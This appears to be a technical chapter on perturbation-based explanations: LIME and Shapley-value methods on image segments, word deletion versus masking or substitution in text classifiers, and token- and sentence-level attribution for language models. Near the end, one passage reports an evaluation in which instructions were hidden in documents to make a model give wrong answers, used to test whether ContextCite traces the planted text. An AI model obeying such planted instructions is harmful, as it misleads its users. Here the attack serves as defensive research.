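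Larger explanations can't fully explain the advantage on removal. Explanations using SAM 2, Segment Anything's successor, covered 16% of the image against 15% for SLIC, yet removing them changed 34 of 50 predictions against 21 for SLIC. A more likely reason is that one segment holds the whole object, so removing it leaves no other part of the object to support the prediction.

Much of DSEG-LIME's advantage seems to depend on leaving objects whole. After the second pass, removing the explanation changed 45 predictions, down from 72, although the explanations shrank only from 17% to 16% of the image. The explanation alone then preserved 63 predictions, fewer than SLIC's 74.

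The advantage also varies a lot between classifiers. In the removal test, DSEG-LIME beat SLIC by 33 predictions on EfficientNetB4, 16 on ResNet-101, 8 on a vision transformer and only 3 on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. On a photograph of a hermit crab against sand of a similar colour, SLIC still divided the image, but Segment Anything returned it as a single segment, which leaves LIME nothing to compare.

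The user study gave a more decisive result. Each of 87 people ranked five explanations for each of 20 images. They put DSEG-LIME first in 1,042 of 1,740 rankings, or 60%, and its average score was 4.16 out of 5. Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher came second with 3.25, and quickshift came last with 1.99. But participants were told the model's prediction and asked which pictures best explained that concept. A clean cut-out of a golden retriever answers that question well whatever the model relied on, so the study measured plausibility.

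### Shapley values on the same masks

*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) had already combined Segment Anything with Shapley values, estimating one for each mask. It speeds up the calculation by using the classifier's internal representations, so it doesn't work with every model.

Knab and colleagues compared Explain Any Concept with DSEG-LIME on a ResNet and 50 images. Removing the explanation changed 38 predictions with Explain Any Concept and 27 with DSEG-LIME. Keeping only the explanation preserved 35 and 20 predictions, respectively. Explain Any Concept's explanations also covered less of the image (11% instead of 25%), but it took 327 seconds per image instead of 8. Both methods get their masks from the same network, so good masks evidently don't guarantee a good explanation. The difference must lie mostly in how the methods select and score the masks.

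*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that Explain Any Concept scores a single flat list of masks only once. If the first segmentation misses a relevant region, no later step can recover it. DSEG-LIME's second pass helps only inside segments that already scored well and contain smaller masks.

### Trees of merged regions

ShapBPT replaces the fixed list with a tree that reaches down to single pixels and needs no object recogniser. The algorithm starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions $A$ and $B$ with the smallest value of

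$$\text{dist}(A, B) = c^2 \cdot a \cdot \sqrt{p}$$

Here $c^2$ is the squared range of colours in the merged region, summed over the three colour channels, $a$ is the region's area and $p$ is its perimeter. Small, evenly coloured, compact regions therefore form first. The area term keeps the tree balanced. Merging ends when one region covers the whole image.

The method then works from the top down, starting by splitting the image into the last two regions to merge. It scores both and keeps splitting the region with the highest score until it reaches its limit on model calls. The model determines only which regions are split further, since the borders come from the pixels alone.

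The scores are Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. When the software scores one half of a split, it keeps the other half together, either fully visible or fully hidden, and averages the two results. The model from the first section outputs 0.9 when the head, body and background are all visible and 0.1 otherwise. If the tree first separates the animal from the background, each gets half of the 0.8 difference in output, and the animal's 0.4 is then split equally between the head and body. The background therefore scores 0.4 and the head and body 0.2 each, although the model's output depends equally on all three and ordinary Shapley values give each about 0.27. The shape of the tree affects the scores even when the smallest units stay the same.

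The budget matters because the software must score each half both with and without the other half. Splitting every region four levels deep takes 170 model calls, and a fifth level raises that to 682. Splitting only the highest-scoring regions avoids most of these calls, but it skips regions whose contents cancel out, like the fur and the collar earlier, because such regions score zero.

Rashid and colleagues find that the tree depends mostly on colour. On 100 photographs, leaving the colour term out of the formula lowered the best overlap with human object outlines by 24%, compared with 4% for leaving out the perimeter. They also asked 20 graduate students to rank four explanations for each of four photographs. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings. Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap from a network's internal activations and gradients, came first in 33%, LIME in 10% and SHAP's tree of rectangles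 in 6%. In pairwise tests, only ShapBPT's lead over the tree of rectangles was clearly significant.

### A consistency condition for trees

*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) requires its tree of segments to satisfy a condition borrowed from image segmentation. If the model assigns a segment to a category, it must also assign any larger segment containing it to that category. For example, a dog's face that the model recognises as a dog shouldn't be merged into a larger segment that the model doesn't recognise as one.

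O-Shap first finds sharp changes in brightness and uses them to outline small segments. It then shows the model each segment on its own, with everything else replaced by a mean value, and merges neighbouring segments that produce similar outputs. It repeats this until one segment covers the whole image, then calculates Owen values on the resulting tree.

Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that this procedure satisfies the condition, but the proof assumes that a merged segment's score is the average of its parts' scores, which isn't generally true of neural networks. The procedure must also eventually merge segments with very different scores, because it ends with the whole image, so merging by similarity can't guarantee the condition at every level. The merging rule can also miss joint evidence. If the model recognises a face only when both eyes are visible, each eye alone may score as low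 as a patch of wall, and the rule can't distinguish an eye from the wall.

Using the classifier to build the units is controversial. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems*, warn of a "short-circuit" when the concepts that explain a classifier also come from it. They compute their units independently of the classifier, as LIME and DSEG-LIME do. O-Shap is more exposed to a short-circuit than ShapBPT, where the classifier only influences how finely each region is divided.

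On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, O-Shap's average overlap with human object outlines was 0.34, against 0.28 for SHAP and 0.22 for h-SHAP, an earlier hierarchical method. O-Shap scored lower than both on agreement with bounding boxes, with 0.47 against 0.61 for SHAP and 0.49 for h-SHAP. These measures all compare the explanation with the object's location. Zhou and colleagues also list a perturbation test, but their results table doesn't include it. They compare their segments with SLIC and rectangles only through example heatmaps, so the effect of the consistency condition remains largely unmeasured.

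### Shapes with names

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) uses units that a reader can describe in words. It chooses a brightness level, finds every connected patch above or below it, and fills any holes. Repeating this at each level produces shapes, any two of which are either separate or nested, like a numeral inside a clock face. To limit their number, the method discards shapes that overlap too much with ones it has already selected.

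Each shape gets one of eight size levels, from under 1% of the image to over half, and a geometric name such as "circle", "rectangle", "elongated" or "complex". KernelSHAP then estimates each shape's score, filling hidden pixels with mid-grey. A pixel stays visible as long as any shape containing it is present, so removing the numeral has no effect while the clock face is present.

A large circle means the same thing in every photograph, unlike superpixel 7, so the scores can be added up over a class. The shape names are not very reliable, though. On 493 photographs of traffic signs, the method found the sign's shape and named it correctly in 74% of cases with a small neural network and 57% with fixed rules. The class summaries are also inconsistent, since Prabhakaran and colleagues write that rectangles are the leading shape in 46% of street-sign explanations, but their table gives 10%.

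Their comparison includes Owen values computed on two trees, one made of rectangles and one from ShapBPT. The table shows insertion and deletion scores averaged over three networks.

| Images | Rectangles, insertion / deletion | ShapBPT, insertion / deletion | MorphoSHAP, insertion / deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.847 / 0.280 | 0.792 / 0.175 | 0.876 / 0.126 |
| Galaxies | 0.843 / 0.083 | 0.811 / 0.074 | 0.876 / 0.116 |
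| Satellite images | 0.683 / 0.384 | 0.633 / 0.330 | 0.885 / 0.116 |
| Waterbirds | 0.889 / 0.280 | 0.907 / 0.292 | 0.889 / 0.257 |
| Tissue | 0.552 / 0.143 | 0.452 / 0.139 | 0.820 / 0.144 |

Rectangles have better insertion scores than ShapBPT on four of the five datasets, but worse deletion scores on four of the five. Regions that follow colour therefore aren't clearly better here than rectangles that ignore the image's content.

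MorphoSHAP's own figures look much stronger, especially on satellite images, but they come from a different procedure. Each step of its curve adds or removes one of MorphoSHAP's shapes, while the other methods use their own units. A shape that covers half the image counts as a single step, so one removal can destroy most of the picture at the start of the curve. The paper also describes the size levels as labels that don't affect which shapes the method uses, yet reducing them from eight to four lowered the insertion score from 0.875 to 0.737.

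In the user study, 43 people saw only the most important part of each image and guessed the class. They were right 90% of the time with MorphoSHAP, 92% with Grad-CAM and 86% with ShapBPT. The size of MorphoSHAP's top shape determined how much of the image every method showed. A correct guess shows that a person can recognise the visible part, but the model may have relied on something else. When asked which heatmap was clearest and most accurate, participants chose MorphoSHAP's 60% of the time.

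### Regions that people draw

With *LIMEcraft*, a person outlines a region or uploads a mask, and the software uses k-means to divide the inside and outside separately into superpixels. The person can choose how many superpixels to use, and the suggested defaults keep them about equal in size. No superpixel crosses the region's border, so a doctor can make sure that none contains both skin and lesion.

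Outlines drawn by a person can direct attention to the evidence that person expects. *LIMEcraft* reduces this risk by also scoring segments outside the outline, so an unexpected ruler mark or hair can still get a high score. But if the person asks for many small segments inside the outline and a few large ones outside, the two areas are hard to compare, because splitting evidence across segments can lower each segment's score.

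The tool also lets users edit the selected region instead of only hiding it. Its creators tried this on a skin lesion classifier that was right only about 65% of the time. The model labelled one lesion a melanocytic nevus, a common mole, with a probability of 55%. After they changed the lesion's colour, the model labelled it a benign keratosis with a probability of 99.8%. Enlarging the lesion or removing the hair around it made melanoma the most probable class. Hiding regions, in any combination, cannot isolate the effects of colour and size that these edits show. However, these are one person's experiments on one image, and *LIMEcraft* leaves it to a specialist to judge whether each edit should have changed the diagnosis.

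### What object-shaped segments can hide

Object masks divide an image by categories that matter to people, but a classifier may use different ones. It might recognise a collie by the texture of its fur, by the border between fur and snow, or by the head alone. An explanation that treats the collie as one segment would highlight the whole dog in all three cases. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that explanations people find intuitive may not match how the model works. They respond to this with their faithfulness scores, mainly the 72 predictions that changed when they removed the highlighted segments.

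That reply answers one version of the worry. If the classifier had relied mainly on the background, removing the object should usually have left the prediction unchanged. The scores reveal much less about which parts of the object the model uses. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 for "collie" whenever the head is visible and 0.1 otherwise. A unit for the whole dog scores 0.8, since removing it lowers the output to 0.1 and showing it alone keeps the output at 0.9. The explanation passes both tests, even though the body has no effect on the output.

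Explanation size could reveal the difference, because the head alone would pass the same tests with fewer pixels. DSEG-LIME produced larger explanations than all four older segmentations on each of the four main classifiers. On EfficientNetB4, Watershed's explanations preserved slightly more predictions than DSEG-LIME's while using 12% of the image rather than 17%. This suggests that the classifier often needs less than the whole object, or that some object segments include pixels it doesn't use.

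Rashid and colleagues defend their comparisons with object outlines by saying that every method faces the same test, but such a test still favours methods that produce object shapes. They also ran an experiment, which they call fully unbiased, with an artificial model whose output is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible. It shows that ShapBPT can recover an object when the object is the evidence. But the artificial model gives every pixel of the object equal weight, so the experiment can't show what happens when a classifier uses only half of the object.

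Segments that follow an object's border can also make the object seem less important than it is. DSEG-LIME fills a hidden segment with its mean colour, so hiding a dog leaves a flat, dog-shaped patch. A classifier that relies on the outline may still recognise the dog, and the explanation would then score the dog too low. Hiding only some of a ragged set of superpixels would leave a less familiar shape.

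Texture is harder to isolate with any kind of segment, because every piece of a furry dog contains fur. In one of Knab and colleagues' examples, EfficientNetB4 classified a cross between a horse and a zebra as a zebra. The first pass of DSEG-LIME highlighted the whole animal, and the second, finer pass picked out the parts with zebra-like stripes. The second explanation of the error is more useful, but it can only use parts that Segment Anything has proposed a mask for. It also doesn't separate the stripes from the shape of the leg or neck they cover, which would require an edit like those in *LIMEcraft*.

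A model with a known shortcut would allow a more direct test, as the identification codes did for text boxes on scanned documents. Waterbirds, one of the datasets in the MorphoSHAP comparison, suits this test because its backgrounds correlate with the type of bird, so a classifier can use them as a shortcut. Prabhakaran and colleagues report only insertion and deletion scores for it, not whether any explanation revealed that the classifier was using the background. Their method never hides pixels outside all of its shapes, yet when no type of shape supports the prediction, its text generator attributes the prediction to "the background context".

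## What does deleting a word measure?

A hidden image region has to be replaced with something, whereas a word can simply be deleted. But the shortened text may mean something different, or be so broken that the model's training data contained little like it. Either problem can change the word's score.

### How LIME switches off a word

By default, LIME splits a text at characters other than letters, digits and underscores. It therefore turns "isn't" into "isn" and "t", and can delete either piece without the other. Each distinct word is one unit, so if a review contains "good" ten times, a single 0 in the presence vector deletes all ten.

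Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) study this default mathematically in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. As with superpixels, LIME's weights ignore the size of a unit, so deleting "good" ten times counts as no bigger a change than deleting "waiter" once. They analyse models that use TF-IDF, which gives each word in a text a number that is higher if the word is frequent in that text and lower if it is common in other texts. For a linear model of this kind, they show that LIME's score for a word is roughly 1.36 times its TF-IDF value times the model's weight for it. The model has only one input for "good" however often the word appears, so one score for all ten occurrences makes sense.

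LIME also has a setting that treats each position in the text as a separate unit and replaces a removed word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" instead of closing the gap. LIME's documentation recommends this setting only for single-character units or classifiers that use word order, which now include every classifier built on a language model. By default, LIME still treats each distinct word as one unit. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text*, a wrapper around LIME, has the opposite default, so the same model and review can get different units depending on which package someone installs.

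### One score for two opposite roles

Suppose a review reads "Dinner was not good but the wait was not long", and a classifier scores how positive it is, starting at 0.5. "Good" adds 0.3, but subtracts 0.3 if the "not" before it is present. "Long" subtracts 0.2, but adds 0.2 if the "not" before it is present.

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| Dinner was not good but the wait was not long | 0.4 |
| Dinner was good but the wait was not long | 1.0 |
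| Dinner was not good but the wait was long | 0.0 |
| Dinner was good but the wait was long | 0.6 |

The first "not" lowers the score by 0.6 and the second raises it by 0.4. If LIME treats each distinct word as one unit, it can only delete both together, which raises the score by 0.2. A reader would conclude that "not" counts slightly against the restaurant, even though the first is part of a serious complaint and the second is part of praise.

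LIME's actual scores would be smaller, because many of its copies also lack "good" or "long". With the default weights and many samples, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give about −0.40 for the first "not" and 0.27 for the second, assuming the model ignores the placeholder. If both occurrences are treated as a single unit, "not" gets −0.13. More samples wouldn't separate the word's two roles, just as they wouldn't separate the fur and the collar in one superpixel.

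Treating each position as a separate unit also has a drawback. If a review contains "awful" five times and one occurrence is enough to make the prediction negative, deleting a single "awful" changes nothing. Each of the five positions then gets a low score, whereas deleting all five as one unit would show their full effect. Positions are still the safer default for a model that uses word order, because a person can add up or regroup low scores but can't recover two opposite effects from one number.

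### Can software truly remove a word?

Sokol and Flach see the ability to truly remove tokens, the words or word pieces that a model processes, as an advantage of text. They add that this is more a property of the model than of the representation. Sridhar and colleagues disagree, listing words in tokenised text alongside pixels as things that software often can't omit. Software can delete the characters, but it is less clear whether the model then receives the same input minus one word.

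Deleting a word can change a model's input for the words that remain, even if the model ignores word order. The version of TF-IDF that Mardaoui and Garreau study scales each text's values so that their squares add up to 1. In a text of four equally weighted words, each has the value 0.5. Deleting one raises the other three to about 0.58.

For a model that uses word order, deletion can also produce a new statement. Without its first "not", the restaurant review is fluent and praises the dinner. The score for "not" then compares the model's output on two opposite claims, which is probably the comparison a reader wants. Other deletions leave ungrammatical text, as when removing "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece" leaves only "It's a". *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) gives this example and describes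 a hypothetical classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting almost any word from a positive review would make that classifier's output less positive, while deleting words from a negative review would change little. The explanation would mostly describe how the classifier handles bad grammar.

How much deletion lowers a classifier's accuracy depends on how many words are removed. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Double Trouble* for classifiers based on BERT, a 2018 language model trained to predict hidden words. The table gives accuracy on intact texts in percent and the loss after each change in percentage points.

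| | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact texts | 87.8 | 90.9 | 69.1 |
| Loss with one token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Loss with one token replaced by BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Loss with LIME's deletions | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Removing one token lowers a model's accuracy only a little, but the altered copies of a text that LIME creates lack about half its words on average. Some of the larger drop in accuracy on these copies comes from missing information, since a person who saw only half the words would also make more mistakes. We can't tell from accuracy alone how much of the drop comes from missing information and how much from broken grammar.

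### Placeholders and hidden tokens

A placeholder keeps the remaining words in their original positions, but the model still processes the placeholder itself. "UNKWORDZ" is an invented string, and a language model will probably split it into several meaningless pieces. ferret, a library that runs LIME on transformer language models, instead uses the model's own mask token, the symbol that marks a hidden word in BERT's original training. According to a comment in ferret's code, masking and removal give different results, but the function implements only masking.

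In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five replacements for hidden tokens. They trained BERT and its successor RoBERTa on film reviews and on sentence pairs, with ten random seeds for each combination, then hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the loss of accuracy. Using the mask token and blocking attention to the hidden tokens did best. Attention is the mechanism that lets a transformer draw information from other positions, so blocking it left the hidden tokens in place but with no influence.

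Deletion did worse, by up to 4.7 points with RoBERTa on film reviews. With BERT on the same task, replacing each token's internal representation with zeros did up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask token. Substitutes from a language model regularly scored more than 10 points below the best replacement.

Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the altered text is to the model. This is reasonable for comparing deletion with mask tokens, since both hide the same words. It works less well when a language model fills in substitute words, because these can change the correct label. If a language model rewrites 80% of a positive review, the result may be a complaint, and a classifier that labels it negative would be correct but scored as wrong.

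They also argue that unfamiliar inputs matter, while accepting that if a trained model's output drops after a replacement, the replacement caused the drop. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on accidents such as the random initial weights. Suppose a classifier was trained only on single words. Masking the word always leaves a lone mask token, which never appeared in training, so every word's score depends on an output that the training data didn't shape.

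Their remedy was to train the classifier on incomplete texts as well. Each text in a training batch appeared twice, once intact and once with 50% to 95% of its tokens hidden. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points, but raised it on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between replacements.

Retraining also changed how important the highlighted words seemed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, hiding the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the ordinary model's confidence by 52 points on average and the retrained model's by 36. Some of the 52-point drop may therefore have been a reaction to the gaps, although the retrained model, like retrained image models, may also rely on different evidence.

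### Substitutes from a language model

In 2020 two groups proposed filling the gap with words that could plausibly stand there. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020), the software hides word $i$ and has BERT estimate the probability of every word that could fill the gap. It runs the classifier on the text with each candidate whose probability exceeds 0.00001, and averages the outputs in proportion to these probabilities. Harbecke and Alt's method samples candidates from BERT instead. Their score is

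$$r_i = f(x) - \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w)$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$ and $p(w \mid x_{-i})$ is the probability of candidate $w$. Kim and colleagues compare log odds instead of probabilities, but the idea is the same.

In one example, a classifier rates "It's also, clearly, great fun" as positive with a score of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the score to 0.890, even though the comma expresses no sentiment. When the comma is instead replaced with words suggested by BERT, "a" leaves the score at 0.977. "Not" lowers it to 0.457, but has a probability of only 0.002, so it reduces the probability-weighted average by only 0.001. Across 500 explanations, neutral words had an average importance score of 0.053 with BERT's substitutes and 0.175 with padding.

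Harbecke and Alt compared their scores with those from deletion on three tasks. The average correlation was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging grammar. The low correlation for grammar makes sense because deleting a word often creates the kind of error the classifier is meant to detect. These results show that the choice of replacement changes the explanation a lot, but they don't show which explanation is better.

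Pham and colleagues found a serious flaw in the averaging. If BERT gives the original word a probability of $q$, the average includes that word with weight $q$, and the formula above becomes

$$r_i = (1-q)\,\big(f(x) - \bar{f}_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where $\bar{f}_{\text{other}}$ is the average output over the other candidates. The score can therefore never exceed $1-q$ in size. In a sentence about "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so its score is at most 0.0003 for any classifier. When Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random ones, the scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero. BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time on their three datasets, so this affects a large share of words.

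A score of zero would mislead a reader who wants to know whether the classifier uses the word "hot", because the substitute has put back what the method was supposed to remove, much as the inpainting network restored the rose hips. The score could still correctly measure something narrower, which is how much "hot" adds when the model already has "air balloons".

The evidence that substituting words improves explanations is also weaker than it first seemed. Kim and colleagues scored explanations by replacing the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions, which is also how they produced the explanations. Pham and colleagues repeated this test and added one that deletes the words instead, and lower scores are better in both.

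| Data and test | Substitutes from BERT | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews, test replaces words | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs, test replaces words | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method scores best on the test that replaces words the way it does. Pham and colleagues therefore also removed the top-ranked words from the training data and trained new classifiers, which should do worse if those words were informative. On film reviews, removing 10% of the words reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6% when the words were ranked by deletion and to 76.2% when they were ranked by substitution. Removing random words reduced it only to 89.2%. Both methods find informative words, and the other five comparisons showed no reliable difference between them.

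LIME removes many words at once, and filling every gap with BERT's most likely word slightly improved its explanations in all versions of the retraining test. Their overlap with words that people had highlighted barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.317. Realistic text seems to help a little when the alternative is badly broken text.

### Newer language models

All of these experiments used BERT, RoBERTa or smaller networks. Most current language models learn by predicting the next token, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, argue that removing tokens gives these models out-of-distribution inputs too. Researchers disagree on what to do instead. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces the word with a mask token and asserts that this introduces no such artifacts. Basu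 and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, avoid mask tokens because they find that these lead to degenerate outputs in next-token models. Hase and colleagues' argument supports avoiding them, since a model that never saw a mask token in training can't have learned to treat it as a missing word.

Basu and Chakraborty's experiment shows how much the replacement can matter. They tested explanations of seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then compared the kept tokens with 50 random sets of the same size, and counted a win each time the explanation's tokens preserved the prediction better than a random set did.

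For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, one set of explanations won 86% of these comparisons with deletion but only 43%, worse than chance, with replacement tokens. On long film reviews the order reversed, with 71% for deletion and 92% for replacement. These gaps are extreme. The median gap on short texts was 1.7 points, and in 5 of 28 cases switching the replacement changed whether an explanation beat chance.

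The explanations came from attention weights and gradients, so the experiment shows that the test depends on the replacement but doesn't show that LIME's scores do. LIME's scores are probably at least as sensitive, since LIME calculates them by removing words. The replacement tokens also produce texts such as "gorgeous a seductive an", which keep the original length but are no more natural than text with gaps.

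*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to a token instead of deleting it, because deletion shifts the positions of later tokens and requires tokenizing the text again. Blocking attention was one of the two best replacement methods in Hase and colleagues' comparison, but it requires access to the model's internals, as does dropping tokens from a vision transformer.

Much stronger language models can now write the substitutes. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) has Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill the gaps while keeping every other word unchanged. In half of the only 20 copies made of each text, Claude chooses words that fit the predicted label, and in the other half it chooses words that should push the prediction towards another label. The instructions for the second half forbid synonyms for important words, to help keep the substitutes from restoring the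 deleted meaning.

They tested the method on 150 texts and compared its scores with words that people had marked as important. They measured the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method reached 0.68 on film reviews and 0.60 on ungrammatical sentences, which they describe as 34% and 135% better than LIME. Those percentages imply that LIME scored about 0.51 and 0.25, so the larger improvement mostly reflects how badly LIME did on the ungrammatical sentences.

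This test measures plausibility, and the models explained were again BERT classifiers. The method also tends to hide words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words. If a classifier had learned that reviews mentioning "Tuesday" are positive, few of the 20 copies might hide that word, and the explanation could miss the shortcut. The test was unlikely to expose this problem, because it included only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly and scored explanations by how well they matched the words people expected to matter.

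## Should a text be divided into tokens, words, phrases or sentences?

Most experiments on deletion hide single words or tokens, but a perturbation method can hide any stretch of text. The smallest common unit is the token, one of the pieces into which a model's tokenizer cuts text before the model processes it. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) give the example of "ailments", which BERT's tokenizer cuts into "ai", "lm" and "ents". These pieces mean little to a reader, so for a user study the researchers averaged the pieces' scores into one score per word. RoBERTa has a different tokenizer, so token explanations of the two models can have different units for the same text.

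Words are easy to find from spaces and punctuation, but finding phrases requires a parser, a program that works out which words depend on which. Larger units include sentences, paragraphs and, in systems that look up documents before answering questions, whole retrieved passages.

### One sentence at three granularities

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a classifier gives these raw scores for "positive":

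| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| Her acting never fails to impress | 3 |
| Her acting fails to impress | −1 |
| Her acting never to impress | 0 |
| Her acting to impress | 1 |

Suppose also that "impress" always adds 1 and that hiding the whole sentence gives 0. With words as units, "never" gets 1.5, "fails" 0.5 and "impress" 1, with either equal weights or Shapley values. A reader learns that "fails" raises the score on average, but not that it does so only alongside "never".

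If "never fails" is a single phrase, it scores 2. The explanation now correctly shows that the phrase counts as praise, but not that deleting "never" would turn the praise into a complaint. If the whole sentence is a single unit, it scores 3. In a long review, scoring whole sentences would show which sentence mattered but not which words were responsible.

None of these explanations shows how the two words combine. On their own, "never" lowers the score by 1 and "fails" lowers it by 2, but together they raise it by 2. The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 2 − (−3) = 5, and this difference is called the interaction between the two words. Some methods estimate interactions directly, but they need much more computation.

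### The cost of small units

A text divided into $n$ units has $2^n$ patterns of presence and absence. A prompt of 2,000 tokens has about $10^{602}$ patterns, while the same prompt divided into 80 sentences has about $10^{24}$. Both are too many to try, so the practical question is how many model calls it takes to get a good estimate.

An ordinary linear surrogate needs at least one more model call than there are units. For a text with 2,000 tokens in 80 sentences, that is 2,001 calls if the units are tokens and 81 if they are sentences. Estimating an interaction for every pair of units would add 1,999,000 coefficients for tokens and 3,160 for sentences. With a large language model, each call can require processing thousands of words.

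### Turning generated text into a number

A surrogate needs a number to predict, but a language model's output is text. If the software has access to the model's probabilities, it can keep the original answer $y$ fixed and compute how likely the model is to produce it from each altered prompt $x$:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it and $\ell$ the answer's length. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum, while *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) divides it by $\ell$. Dividing by $\ell$ doesn't change the ranking for a single answer, because every score is divided by the same number.

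Some commercial models return only text, so the software has to generate a new answer from each altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, compare the TF-IDF values of the two answers' words. This takes little compute but can miss a reversal of meaning. If every word had equal weight, "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" would have a similarity of 0.89. Other measures compare embeddings, or use a second model to judge whether one answer follows from the other.

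The measure used to compare two answers affects the explanation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared BERTScore, which matches the answers' tokens by their embeddings, with a score from a separate summarization model. The resulting rankings of input units had an average Spearman correlation of 0.75 for news summaries and 0.83 for question answering. When they tested explanations by removing the top-ranked text, those based on log probability did well whichever measure they used to score the change.

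Participants in their user study had a different preference. In one comparison, 54.5% of 88 machine-learning practitioners thought the BERTScore explanation better showed how the model had produced its summary, while 35.2% chose the log probability explanation. They judged highlighted text by eye, so this is evidence about plausibility.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests whether sentences selected from a prompt reproduce an answer better than the rest of the prompt does. Sentences that the models themselves identified as important did worse than the rest when measured by cosine similarity.

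### A sparse surrogate over sentences

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, explain which sentences of a supplied text led a model to write a given statement. ContextCite deletes each sentence with probability one half and computes the probability $p$ of the original statement. It converts $p$ to $g = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a linear model can easily predict values outside the range from 0 to 1. It then fits a linear surrogate with the Lasso:

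$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(g_i - b - w \cdot v_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the presence vector of copy $i$, $n$ is the number of copies, $d$ is the number of sentences and $w_j$ is the attribution of sentence $j$. The penalty sets most attributions to zero, so the method can work with fewer copies than sentences. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

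This works only if few sentences matter. When $k$ of the $d$ units matter, the number of copies needed grows roughly as $k \log d$. Dividing 80 sentences into 2,000 tokens multiplies $\log d$ by only 1.7, but $k$ can grow much more because one relevant sentence may contain ten relevant words.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried words as units on DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage, and found that the scores predicted the effect of random deletions less well than they had for sentences. They suggest that more words than sentences matter to each statement, or that words depend on one another more than sentences do. But the sentence experiments used other datasets, so the weaker result may also reflect the change of task.

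Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave the sentence version a stronger test by hiding instructions in a document to make the model give a wrong or useless answer, so they knew what had caused it. For one type of attack on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks. In an apparent failure on another model, it instead attributed the response to a sentence about a man who had set himself on fire. That model refused the article even without the attack, so the explanation was probably right.

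Sentences aren't fully independent units either. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John. Earlier statements in a model's answer can also hide a source's influence on later ones. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", ContextCite leaves the first statement in place when it explains the second, so the document that supplied the birth year may get a score near zero.

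Sentence scores are too coarse for some questions because they can't single out a word or number within a sentence. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, argue for token-level attribution when a user asks where a number, year or name came from. In one of ContextCite's word-level examples, an answer listed three field goals, and the highest-scoring word was "26", the length in yards of one of them.

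### Shapley values for every token

TokenSHAP lets the user choose tokens or longer strings as units. It first removes each unit on its own, then removes random combinations of units. A unit's score is the average similarity of the new answers to the original answer when the unit is present, minus the average when it is absent.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt call these scores Shapley values, but this difference averaged over all possible combinations is the Banzhaf index, which dilutes joint evidence much more than Shapley values do.

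Randomly sampling combinations of tokens to remove also takes many model calls when the prompt is long. In one experiment, it improved on removing single tokens only when the software sampled at least 40% of all combinations, which is about 410 calls for 10 tokens and 419,000 for 20.

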